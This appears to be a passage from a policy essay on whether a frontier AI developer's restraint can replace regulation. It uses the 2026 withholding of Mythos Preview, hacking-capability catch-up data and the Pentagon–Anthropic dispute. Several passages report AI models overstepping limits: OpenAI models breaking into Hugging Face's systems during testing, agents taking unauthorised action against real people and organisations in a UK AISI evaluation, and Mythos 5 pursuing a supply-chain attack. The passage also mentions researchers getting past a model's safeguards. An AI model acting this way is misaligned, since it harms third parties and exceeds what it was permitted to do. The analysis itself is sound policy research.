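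Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. Its written promises were a poor guide to its conduct. Someone who read only version 3.0 would probably have expected less restraint than Anthropic showed, while anyone who had relied on version 2.2 would have expected a protection that no longer existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary steps alongside proposed principles for legislation. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

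### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

AI companies have written safety frameworks only since 2023, but other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. American chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1989. By then, accidents such as the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands of people in India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

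Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member for persistent violations but never did.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using data on toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. This made the comparison between members and non-members fairer than one based on raw totals.

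Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main comparisons, members then improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that membership reassured the public, so dirty firms felt less pressure to clean up. A second test, based on firms that joined or left during the period, found no significant effect. King and Lenox therefore avoid claiming strongly that the programme did harm, though they found no sign that it improved members' performance.

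Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox later attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme may even have helped by drawing attention to non-members. But *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for an Australian research council, had also found collective-action problems in Responsible Care, because each company could gain from the shared reputation while leaving the effort to others.

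The industry later replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups, and need impartial checks of compliance.

### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to King and Lenox's summary of his work, the political scientist Joseph Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Peers and insurers put pressure on operators, but so did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

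| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 firms in 1990, 160 by 1996 | A smaller group of operators | A few companies |
| Who checks compliance | Each firm | The institute, backed by the regulator | Mostly the developer, until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, never used | The regulator can order a shutdown | Fines under American state laws; market restrictions in the EU |
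| Competition between members | Normal | Reduced by government regulation | Intense |

AI developers resemble the chemical companies in important ways. They mostly assess themselves, their frameworks often describe procedures without setting a measurable level of risk, and one company's accident can damage the reputation of all. Competition law also limits how far rivals can punish one another. But a few frontier companies can watch one another more easily than 160 chemical firms could, and SB 53 already lets California fine a developer that breaks its published framework. The chemical industry is also only one case, and pollution from a working plant is more familiar than the harm a new model might do.

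King and Lenox's study would be impossible to repeat for AI. They could test the chemical industry's claims because the law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme. No similar public record exists of dangerous behaviour by AI models or of failed safeguards. Studies of AI companies therefore have to grade documents, which makes it hard to detect a company whose practice is worse than its documents suggest.

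The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that companies can supervise one another effectively, but its approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI, even though both industries have few companies. Nuclear operators had less to fear from a competitor that cut corners, because regulation limited competition between them. A frontier developer that waits for a safety review can lose customers within weeks. Safety rules are also harder to enforce on a model than on a reactor at a fixed site, because no inspector can shut down a model once its developer has published the weights.

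INPO could also turn to a regulator with the power to order a shutdown. King and Lenox report that the institute twice disclosed its assessment of an operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. An institute of AI developers could give its findings to CAISI, which could not order anyone to stop.

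## When can a developer's restraint replace public regulation?

Whether a company's decision to delay a release can replace a law depends on how much of the possible harm the company would pay for and on what its rivals do in the meantime. A short calculation shows how these two factors interact.

### The arithmetic of holding back

Let p be the chance that releasing a model causes a disaster, and L the total cost of that disaster. Let s be the share of that cost the developer would have to pay, and r the chance that a rival soon releases an equivalent, equally dangerous model.

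If the developer releases its model, society's expected loss is pL. If it withholds the model, the rival may still release one, so the expected loss is rpL. Withholding therefore saves society p(1 − r)L, but it saves the developer only the fraction s of that. A company that cares only about profit will withhold the model if sp(1 − r)L exceeds what the delay would cost it.

The figures below are invented. Suppose p is 1%, L is $100 billion, s is 5%, and the delay would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales.

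| Invented case | r | Withholding saves society | Withholding saves the developer | What a profit-seeking developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | 0 | $1 billion | $50 million | Releases |
| A rival will probably follow | 0.8 | $200 million | $10 million | Releases |
| A rule makes every developer wait | 0 | $1 billion | $50 million | Waits, because the law requires it |

When no rival is close, the company releases the model even though waiting would save society five times what it would cost the company. The company would benefit from waiting only if it bore at least 20% of the harm. Stricter liability could make it bear more of the harm, up to the value of its assets and insurance.

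When a rival will probably follow, better motives do little to help. Four-fifths of the danger remains whatever the developer decides, so even one that treated all of society's losses as its own would save only $200 million by waiting, which is exactly what the delay costs. If the rival were any more likely to follow (a higher r), waiting would cost more than it saved.

The chance that at least one capable rival will release soon rises quickly with the number of rivals. If each has a 20% chance of releasing and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one rival, 49% with three and 79% with seven. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but one company's restraint still tends to achieve less as more rivals become able to undo it.

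A rule that bound all seven rivals would bring r back to zero, and society would save the full $1 billion. If the rule missed one rival, r would be 0.2 and society would save $800 million, so a rule with a gap can still be worth having. The gap is more serious if the rule leaves out the developer most likely to release. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open-source models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

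This model omits the damage a disaster would do to the developer's reputation, which could cost it far more than the damages a court awards, so 5% may understate its incentive to be careful. The model also counts only the company's lost sales from a delay, not the loss to people who would have used the product. Some of those sales would go to a rival, which hurts the company without hurting society. A rule binding all developers would reduce the company's loss, because no competitor could take its customers, but it would make the users of every delayed model wait.

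Anthropic's conduct in April 2026 does not fit the profit-seeking case with these numbers. It withheld Mythos Preview and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to security work (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the commitment is still more than a token sum. Anthropic may have put a high value on its reputation, expected the delay to cost little, or cared about harm it would never have to pay for.

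The calculation's most important omission is that people can repair software before a rival releases its model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that repairs during the delay halve the chance of disaster. With r at 0.8, waiting then cuts the expected loss from $1 billion to $400 million, a saving of $600 million instead of $200 million. Restraint can therefore be worthwhile even when a rival is almost certain to follow, provided the rival takes long enough and defenders use the time to make repairs.

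### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Catch-up time is how long it takes for a rival or an open-weight model to offer a capability that one developer has withheld. Mythos Preview is a good case for measuring it because UK AISI ran several models through the same simulated attack. In the test, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

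Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. On that evidence, Anthropic's lead lasted just over two weeks.

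That 16-day figure is too short, however, because OpenAI had matched only the early version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI first tested, not the stronger one Anthropic was withholding. The newer, stronger version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this was the version Anthropic's partners received. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests and found it roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

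In its accounts of these two tests, UK AISI does not say whether the models' safeguards were on. This matters because a model that can break into a network during a test may refuse to do so for a customer. Mosk notes that the public version of GPT-5.5 restricts high-risk hacking requests and that OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. A rival model with equal abilities is therefore an equivalent release in the sense of r if its safeguards are easy to get around, but not if they are strong.

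The same is true of Fable 5, which reached the public 63 days after the April announcement. Its release ended Anthropic's restriction, but as long as its safeguards held, it did not give everyone the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers got past some of those safeguards within days.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models are a better measure of when a withheld ability becomes available to anyone, because users can remove the models' safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

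The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

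A lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. But UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese open-weight developer, came close to part of that ability sooner. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and published the weights later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a rare CAISI publication after the June halt, reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20. The testers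 had switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That would make it about as good at hacking as the closed models of early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview.

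Newer tests are less conclusive. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, describes a comparison by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated networks and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

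The Israeli security company A Security published a test on 23 November in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in sample web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It beat every closed model in the comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models ran inside the company's own attack software, which may have made up for some of their weaknesses. Finding planted flaws is also easier than taking over a well-defended network.

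On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards disabled, had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, but the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. Even so, the results suggest that the abilities developers now restrict go well beyond those of April, and that a new catch-up period has begun for them.

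For a model like Mythos Preview, r was probably fairly low over the first two months if the danger came mainly from open-weight copies, but much higher over a year. One company's restraint can replace a short compulsory delay, but it is a much poorer replacement for a lasting ban because the company cannot stop others from releasing models with the same ability.

### What defenders did with the time

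Mosk provides the best evidence on how companies with early access used the delay. He compared public records of software flaws at 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing with those at Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, reporting about 36 more flaws per firm each month. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them.

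The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Anthropic chose firms that make some of the world's most widely used software, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, Mosk's comparison of the same firms with large non-Chinese ones gives an increase of about 40%, which is still substantial but much less than a doubling.

The model's own contribution is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's credits paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model improved more clearly at writing working attacks than at finding flaws. If that is right, the restriction helped mainly by keeping attackers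 from using the model while defenders searched, and some of the searching could have started earlier with public models.

Finding more flaws is useful only if attackers don't exploit them first. Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms, while the number exploited did not change. Disclosures more than doubled, which alone would cut the share by more than half, so much of the improvement is arithmetic. Still, the result shows that the extra disclosures did not give attackers easy targets, which was a real danger.

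These data don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Defenders may have fixed flaws that attackers would have found a few months later, in which case most of the benefit would not appear in the data. They may also have fixed many flaws that nobody would ever have exploited. Mosk also cannot observe whether customers installed the repairs, which protect only those who did.

Firms outside the programme received some indirect help. Independent researchers who are paid for each flaw they report found it harder to compete with companies that had Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

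Nine weeks was probably too short to finish the work. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first month, most of which were still undisclosed at that point. In June, the Glasswing firms were still disclosing more than four times as many flaws as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organisations on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's public release, so they had very little time to use their advantage. However, Fable's safeguards were meant to keep attackers from gaining the same abilities.

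A regulator setting the length of a delay would want to know how quickly firms were making and installing fixes, and could extend the delay if they fell behind. Anthropic had to weigh the same information against the cost to its own business.

### Harm before release

Withholding a model from release cannot prevent harm it causes during testing. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called "an even more capable pre-release model" broke into Hugging Face's systems after OpenAI asked them to solve a hacking challenge during pre-deployment testing. OpenAI had not released the more capable model to anyone, so withholding it from customers could not have prevented the attack.

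The calculation above should also include q, the chance that a model causes the disaster while it is still inside the company. Withholding the model does not reduce the expected loss from this, qL, whatever rivals do. If q were 0.1%, again an invented figure, that loss would be $100 million. It could grow if the developer withheld the model for longer while still using it internally.

This danger remains when a public tester runs the model. In one of UK AISI's routine hacking evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. A law that required government testing before release would therefore need rules, in force before testing began, on how developers and testers isolate models.

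The attack also showed that developers' caution can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, the safeguards on American frontier models stopped them from helping, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that a ban on Chinese models would have prevented this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic of open release replied in the same publication that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

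Verified defenders need quick access to capable models in an emergency, but that doesn't mean everyone else should have the same access permanently. Developers could meet much of the defenders' need by approving organisations such as Hugging Face before an attack.

### Six conditions, applied to two models

Private restraint comes closest to replacing a public rule when six conditions hold:

- Few developers can build an equivalent model, so that one company's decision matters.
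- Those developers would bear enough of the harm to want roughly what the public wants.
- Catch-up time is longer than the time defenders need.
- Outsiders can verify the danger and the safeguards.
- The developer can reverse its decision if it turns out to be wrong.
- The model does no serious harm before release.

The table applies them to Mythos Preview and to GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Z.ai cited GLM-5.3's hacking ability when it announced a two-week delay before publishing the model's weights, and that it gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments.

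| Condition | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable developers | Mostly met, though OpenAI was close behind | Not met; several closed models had similar or greater ability |
| Shared incentives | Partly met; Anthropic accepted a cost, but no rule held rivals to the same choice | Weak; Z.ai also gains from wide use of its model |
| Long catch-up time | Partly met; open-weight models took months, but repairs were unfinished | Doubtful; two weeks is a short time for repairs |
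| Outside verification | Partly met; UK AISI tested the model with Anthropic's consent | Weak at the announcement, which relied on Z.ai's own results |
| Reversibility | Mostly met; Anthropic could revoke access | Met only until publication |
| No harm before release | Uncertain; outsiders see little of internal use | Uncertain for the same reason |

Anthropic's decision to restrict release was a reasonable temporary substitute for a rule. A law could still have helped by requiring OpenAI to prove that GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and by letting someone other than Anthropic decide when to end the restriction.

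Z.ai's two-week delay was useful if it let partners repair serious flaws, and it shows that publishers of open-weight models can exercise restraint too. But according to Mosk, vendors take an average of 34 days to fix a flaw attackers are already using, more than twice as long as the delay, although they fix half of such flaws within 9 days.

A public rule would not necessarily have done better. American regulators could restrict American companies that host GLM-5.3, but they could not order Z.ai, which is based in Beijing, to keep the model's weights private. Only the Chinese authorities could do that, and the standards they set for generative AI do not cover hacking.

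## Who answers for a private release decision?

Suppose that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026, that it chose the model's early users as well as any public agency would have, and that the programme prevented many attacks. A company that wanted the model and did not get it could still ask who made that choice, by what rule, and where it could object.

### Who could defend themselves first

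Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, for which it lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Only one is a bank, and two (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) compete with security vendors that were not on the list. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic.

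The list is still easy to defend. Billions of people depend on these organisations' software, so a repair at Microsoft protects far more people than a repair almost anywhere else. Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread soon to less careful users, which was a good reason to start with organisations that could act quickly.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The larger group covered more than 15 countries and reportedly included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

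The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic briefed senior officials from several U.S. agencies before anyone outside the company got the model, and later gave government partners access. UK AISI received it for testing. Anthropic's terms excluded Chinese companies. Other governments had reason to want the model too, because their hospitals and tax offices run on software that an attacker could break into. Anthropic has not published a full list of the governments that asked for access or the ones it refused, so outsiders cannot judge how it treated them.

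The published criteria were thin. Anthropic said it was looking for organisations responsible for critical software, and it required the June partners to meet its security requirements. These conditions do not settle how to choose between applicants who meet them. Suppose a browser maker with a billion users and a company whose software runs a small country's water supply are competing for the last place. The browser maker should get it if the aim is to protect the most people, but the water company has the better claim if the aim is to help whoever would be most helpless in an attack. Engineers can estimate how many flaws the model would find in each product, but they have no special authority on which aim matters more. Refused applicants also have no publicly known way to appeal.

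### Explanation, questions and consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister, or an institution, such as a court.

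A developer answers to several forums, but to very different degrees:

| Forum | Must the developer explain its decision? | Can the forum ask questions? | What can the forum do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes | Yes | Replace the chief executive; OpenAI's can also reverse a release decision |
| Investors | Mainly where it affects their money | Yes, and large ones get better answers | Sell their shares or vote against directors |
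| Customers | Only as far as the contract requires | Large ones can, during negotiations | Move to a rival, if there is one |
| Courts | Once somebody with a legal claim sues | Yes, and they can order the company to hand over documents | Award damages or issue orders |
| Regulators | On risks and safeguards | California's attorney general and the European Commission can | Impose fines; the Commission can also restrict a model |
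| Excluded organisations and the wider public | No | Only through journalists and legislators | Criticise the company |

The board meets all of Bovens's conditions, but its members have a duty to the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that requirement, so a hospital that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing could not. The trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company, which helps, but the public does not choose them.

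Courts are better able to hold a developer responsible for releasing a model than for refusing access to it. If a released model helps someone shut down a hospital, the patients know they were harmed and may have a claim against the developer, though it would be hard to win. If Anthropic refused a company access to Mythos Preview and criminals then attacked that company, it would have to show that the model would have found the flaw the criminals used. It would also need a law giving it some right to the model, and no such law is obvious.

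Regulation leaves a similar gap. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, so a developer can give its friends early access and still comply fully. The people in the table's last row therefore have the strongest complaint about Project Glasswing and the least power to pursue it.

Bovens also values accountability because it helps institutions learn, which even a developer with excellent judgement needs to do. Anthropic knows how many flaws its partners found but much less about what happened at the organisations it turned down. Letting those organisations appeal would have been an easy way to find out what it had missed when choosing partners.

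### Consent, results and unchecked power

Theories of legitimacy disagree about where the right to make such a decision comes from.

The oldest modern answer is consent. John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another person's political power without agreeing to it. A company that withholds a model can easily meet this standard, because people who cannot buy something have not come under the seller's rule. The standard is much harder to meet when a company releases a model, since the hospital's patients never agreed to the extra risk. Taken literally, it is too strict, because a single objector could block any new model, car or medicine.

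Later theories therefore often replace individual consent with participation. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Nobody could hold such a discussion before every release, but a legislature can come closer by debating a general rule in public and hearing from hospitals, software makers and developers. The same test applies to a company that gives a model to some people and withholds it from others. Anthropic says it worked with its existing partners, the security industry, volunteer software maintainers and the US government before expanding Project Glasswing, so many of those it consulted already had access.

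In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which decisions have when they reflect what the people want, from output legitimacy, which they have when they effectively serve the common good. Output legitimacy is the best basis for a developer's claim to legitimacy. The Glasswing companies disclosed far more flaws than before, and their customers benefited without having voted for the programme. A company can make the same kind of argument for releasing a useful and reasonably safe model, but not for withholding a harmless one.

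On Scharpf's account, however, one good decision does little to justify the arrangement. He expects institutions both to solve problems effectively and to prevent abuse of power, so the arrangement would also have to produce good decisions under a worse chief executive. Project Glasswing had nothing built in to ensure that. It also matters whom the decision serves, because an American list of launch partners may have been the best one for Americans but a poor one for people elsewhere.

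The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what can be wrong with a good decision. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that no one can interfere in your choices as they please. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the slave depends on the master's continued kindness. Pettit would make the powerful take account of the interests of the people they affect, and give those people an effective way to contest decisions.

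Anthropic's good intentions were not enough when it withheld a model, because its partners depended on access that it could revoke, and the organisations left out depended on a judgement they could not challenge. A company that releases a model decides how much danger other people will face, so those people also need a way to object. Publishing the weights ends the developer's power over the model's users, but it may leave everyone else more exposed to attackers, and nobody can restrain those attackers by changing the terms of service.

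Standards based on consent and participation demand the most of a developer releasing a model, while those based only on results demand the least. Pettit's standard falls in between and is the most practical for a decision that may take days. Under it, a developer can act without a vote but must give reasons under rules that people know in advance, and someone else must be able to overturn the decision.

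### Declining to sell your own product

A developer might reply that this is irrelevant because it built the model and may decline to sell it. American competition law starts from a similar position. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a company's right to choose its customers, as long as it was not trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

The reply works well for a model that the developer withholds from everyone, and it also works when rivals sell something similar. It is weaker when people need the product for something basic and cannot get it elsewhere. Pettit thinks that refusing to sell is sometimes a form of interference, as when a pharmacist refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs.

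Security can create such a need, though less often than it first appears. In early April a company without Mythos Preview was hardly worse off than it had been in March, because few attackers had a comparable model. As rivals caught up, attackers gained access to comparable models, but so did defenders. The danger arises when attackers have such a model and a particular defender does not. This might happen if somebody stole the model, for example, and there were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within weeks.

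Hugging Face came close to this situation in July, when American models' safeguards hindered its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. If no Chinese open-weight model had been available instead, OpenAI could hardly have defended itself by saying it was free to choose its customers.

Private release decisions can also threaten livelihoods, though more slowly. A small security company competing with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had Mythos Preview from the first day, could probably survive nine weeks without the model, but it might not survive a permanent disadvantage if customers came to expect the kind of search that only a restricted model can do. OpenAI has given no end date for its limits on GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities, so its choice of who may use them could eventually determine which security companies survive.

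Need alone does not give a company a right to the model, and handing a dangerous tool to every small security company would defeat the purpose of restricting it. These companies can fairly claim a decision under published criteria, a reason if the answer is no, and a second opinion from someone who did not make the first decision. Often they would not need the model, because a developer could search their software itself and send them the results. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, which would meet part of their need. Reviewing requests this way or searching the companies' software would cost little beside the $100 million in credits Anthropic committed to the programme.

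Governments have regulated indispensable private services before. In the 1870s nine firms controlled the Chicago warehouses through which much of the Midwest's grain passed. Illinois capped storage prices, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) because the public had an interest in how the owners used their property. The legislature protected the farmers, and the Court only allowed it to do so. A company denied access to a frontier model would probably also have to wait for legislators to act.

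### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had already supplied the model and was trying to limit how the Pentagon used it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

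On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March under two statutes.

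The Pentagon's best argument is about legitimacy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because it believes the people who set the terms of war should be those most accountable to voters. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also worried that having to call Anthropic could be dangerous during an attack. He said the company had told him in December that the Pentagon would need to do so in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

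Michael also doubted that Anthropic would be a dependable supplier. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

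Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits partly on technical grounds, saying he did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

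AFPI is right that no voter chose Anthropic to write the rules of war. But a limit that both sides know before the sale is more like a manufacturer's warning about what a product can safely do than like a veto. Approving individual uses during an operation would be different, which is why Michael's account of the phone call deserves to be taken seriously. Even so, the call would only have loosened the limits, because the contract otherwise prohibited those uses entirely.

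The argument about a veto also depends on whether the Pentagon could use another vendor. Hegseth said it had many others. If so, Anthropic's right to decline was about as strong as such a right can be. If Claude was irreplaceable, Anthropic had real power over military decisions, and the Pentagon's complaint was much stronger. Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that the Pentagon couldn't afford to lose it.

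The limit on surveillance is harder to classify. If Amodei is right that the law is out of date, Americans' privacy depended on a clause in a supplier's contract, which the next supplier might not insist on. Congress is the proper body to update the law, and it had not done so.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court, and the results conflict.

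| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
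| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Right to respond | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Effect | Set aside this designation and found the wider bans unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

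Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the statutes. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not disagree with the Californian court's reading of the narrower statute. But differences in wording don't explain why the two courts, looking at the same events, disagreed about the government's reasons for acting.

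Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied heavily on the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later talked with the company they had called a threat about using Mythos Preview. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the punishment that went beyond that.

The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the judges thought it reasonable to fear that a later version might refuse tasks the Pentagon needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery.

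This reading could apply well beyond military surveillance contracts. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could in principle designate any supplier whose safeguards it disliked. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in her dissent, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

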